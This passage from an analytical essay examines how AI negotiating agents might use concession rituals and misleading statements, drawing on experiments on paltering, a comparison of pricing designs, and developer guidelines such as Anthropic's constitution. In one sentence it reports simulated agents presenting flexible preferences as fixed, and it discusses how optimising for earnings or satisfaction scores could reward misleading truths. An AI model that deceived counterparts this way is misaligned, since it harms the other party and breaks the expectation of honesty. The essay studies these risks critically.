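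Rogers and colleagues tested how these tactics affect the other side by having 80 students sell a piece of land, face to face, to an assistant playing the buyer. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the students asked what the buyer planned to do with it. All the buyers intended commercial development. Some admitted this, some said they planned housing, and some gave answers like "We have only ever developed residential property before."

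Each student then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. The buyer secretly wrote $60 million every time, and the sale price was the average of the two figures.

| Buyer's answer | Seller's lowest price | Implied sale price | Seller's trust before learning the truth (1 to 7) | Buyer's honesty, rated after learning the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $53.6 million | $56.8 million | 4.67 | 5.99 |
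| True but misleading | $46.5 million | $53.2 million | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| False | $45.2 million | $52.6 million | 4.82 | 2.32 |

The misleading truth worked almost as well as the lie. It lowered the implied sale price by about $3.6 million, which cost each student about $1.80 of a real bonus. Yet the misled students trusted the buyer as much as the others did and were about as willing to negotiate with the same person again. When students learned the buyer's real plans, their willingness to negotiate again fell by about 2.1 points after either kind of deception, but by only 0.3 after an honest answer.

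This is one experiment with fairly few participants, and the deception was about what the land was worth to the buyer, not about a concession or a stated limit. A lie about a limit may do less damage because people expect it. But people don't seem to discount such claims completely. In Tey and colleagues' experiments, shrinking concessions worked better when the seller also claimed to be near the limit.

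A false belief of this kind does not seem to undo the buyer's consent in an ordinary silent retreat. The buyer in deal B knows what the car is and what it costs, and has agreed to the exchange. Shoppers rarely know a shop's profit margin, but we still consider their purchases voluntary. If the seller lies about the limit, however, the buyer stops bargaining because of a false statement meant to make them stop. They have still agreed to pay 8,500, but only because they thought nothing better was available.

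The tactic affects buyers' satisfaction more than their consent. A buyer may be pleased to have won a concession that never happened. The company would be arguing in a circle if it used this satisfaction to justify the tactic, because the tactic produced it.

### The case for keeping the ritual

An agent may still have reason to make concessions instead of naming one price and sticking to it. People are often less happy with an opponent who won't change their offer, and on eBay, sellers who wouldn't do so closed fewer deals. Some negotiators also need a concession to show to an employer or a union. If concessions keep these people negotiating, refusing to make any leaves both sides worse off.

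The agent also has a duty to its principal. If it announced at the start that the seller would accept as little as 6,000, a buyer could offer 6,001 and keep nearly the whole surplus. Honesty can't require this disclosure, because honest bargainers would then lose to dishonest ones. An agent can decline to reveal a limit without lying about it.

Three possible designs for the car seller's agent show why this question matters. Suppose for simplicity that a fair price is 8,000, which splits the surplus equally.

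| Design | Opening price | Final price | Buyer keeps | Seller keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm price with an explanation | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Buyers who expect movement leave |
| Ritual that ends at a fair price | 9,500 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Buyers who accept early overpay |
| Ritual used to gain share | 11,000 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 2,500 | Some buyers leave angry and the rest overpay |

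The ritual that ends at a fair price earns the seller no more per sale than the firm price. The seller gains only if the ritual closes more sales, and each extra sale also leaves a buyer 2,000 better off. This is the strongest case for the ritual, because both sides benefit and nobody has to be content with a worse price.

The ritual used to gain share earns the seller 500 more per sale than the fair ritual. The seller earns more overall unless the higher prices drive away more than one in five of the buyers it would otherwise have had. A principal who cares only about money will often want this design, and the buyers' satisfaction is no reason for that principal to stop using it.

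Even the fair ritual can harm people who don't haggle. A buyer who accepts 9,500 straight away keeps 500 instead of 2,000. Something similar happened to some workers in Hart and Schweitzer's experiments, where the employer was ready to pay everyone 250 points. The 36 people who proposed or accepted less in the second experiment averaged 198, and the 28 who did so in the sixth averaged 169. The agent could avoid this by charging 8,000 even when someone accepts a higher price. It would also need an independent basis for the 8,000, such as recent sales of similar cars, because it doesn't know the buyer's limit and has a motive to guess high.

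The firm price needs the same evidence, and the buyer has to be able to check it. Hart and Schweitzer's fixed wage came with no such evidence, so their results may understate how well people would respond to a firm price they could see was fair. The agent could also offer real choices, such as the car for 8,000 with new tyres or 7,700 without. The buyer would then really influence the deal, and Ward and colleagues' experiment suggests that people value feeling that they have influence.

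### What developers ask of their models

Whether an agent would follow a principal's instruction to use the ritual for gain depends partly on the rules its developer has set. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes Claude's principals from the other people and agents in a conversation. One of its examples of a non-principal is another AI agent negotiating with Claude for someone else.

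Under the constitution, Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". So Claude may try to get its principal a good price and has no duty to secure a fair share for the other side. But it must not lie to them about a limit. The constitution's honesty standard also rules out paltering, which is deliberately creating a false impression with technically true statements.

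The silent retreat is harder to judge. A company might instruct Claude to open at 11,000 and come down slowly. Under the constitution, Claude should follow unusual instructions from businesses if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, but give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. Making money on a car is a legitimate reason, and the harm to any one buyer is modest. Being considerate could mean not exploiting an obviously confused buyer, or little more than good manners.

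Anthropic also writes that it wants people to leave their interactions with Claude "feeling better off". In the surrounding passage, which is mainly about users, Anthropic makes clear that this feeling should come from real value, like the value of a good friend, and warns against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. However, the buyer in deal B would meet the standard of "feeling better off" if it were taken alone.

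OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. Such a framework needs to cover counterparts explicitly, because a rule against misleading users does not by itself protect a supplier bargaining with the user's agent.

Written rules also don't guarantee that agents will follow them. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, agents sometimes presented a flexible preference as fixed. A rule against false statements could even encourage an agent to mislead with true ones if its developer trains it to earn as much as possible and checks only whether each sentence is true.

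### Measuring the counterpart's share

A company will probably survey people to find out whether its agent treats them well. In the land sale, a survey taken straight after the negotiation would have shown that misled sellers trusted the buyer at least as much as the other sellers did, although they had earned less. A company that adjusted its agent to raise such scores could end up rewarding whatever made people feel good about worse terms.

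*Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* distinguishes factors that improve both terms and feelings from those that improve one and undermine the other. A satisfaction score is a reasonable guide to terms only when it reflects factors that improve both. Complaints and repeat business are also unreliable guides to terms, since people who don't know they did badly won't complain and may come back.

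Telling people the other side's limit before surveying them would make their satisfaction a better measure of fairness, but still an imperfect one. Even the coin buyers who had done very well were somewhat less satisfied once they knew the seller's limit. A company would therefore have to compare the satisfaction of informed buyers across different versions of its agent, rather than treat every drop as a sign of unfairness.

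Surplus share measures the division directly, but it requires both reservation prices. The company knows its own, or can record it before the bargaining starts. The buyer's is harder to find out, and errors in it can change the calculated share a lot. At a price of 8,500, a buyer whose limit is 10,000 has captured 37.5% of the surplus. If the limit is actually 9,000, the share is only 17%, and if it is 12,000, the share is 58%.

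The company can't rely on asking buyers for their limits, because a buyer who might deal with it again has good reason to understate theirs. It also can't rely on the offers a buyer turned down, since people often refuse prices they would eventually accept. An independent auditor could collect both sides' limits confidentially before the negotiation and publish only averages. Buyers would still need to trust the auditor and know their own limits, which many people work out only as they bargain.

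When only the price is being negotiated, a company can learn a lot without knowing anyone's limit. It could randomly assign similar buyers to two versions of its agent and compare what they pay, much as Project Deal did with two models. If one version charges 1,000 more for the same car, each buyer assigned to it who would have bought from either version has lost 1,000.

The company would also have to count the buyers who left. Their losses are hard to value because the limits are unknown, but their number is easy to report.

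Contracts that cover several issues require more information to assess. For Walmart's suppliers, an auditor would have to value everything each supplier gave up and received. The auditor could then calculate each side's gain and the total, which would show whether a satisfied supplier had shared in new value or had been happy to accept less.
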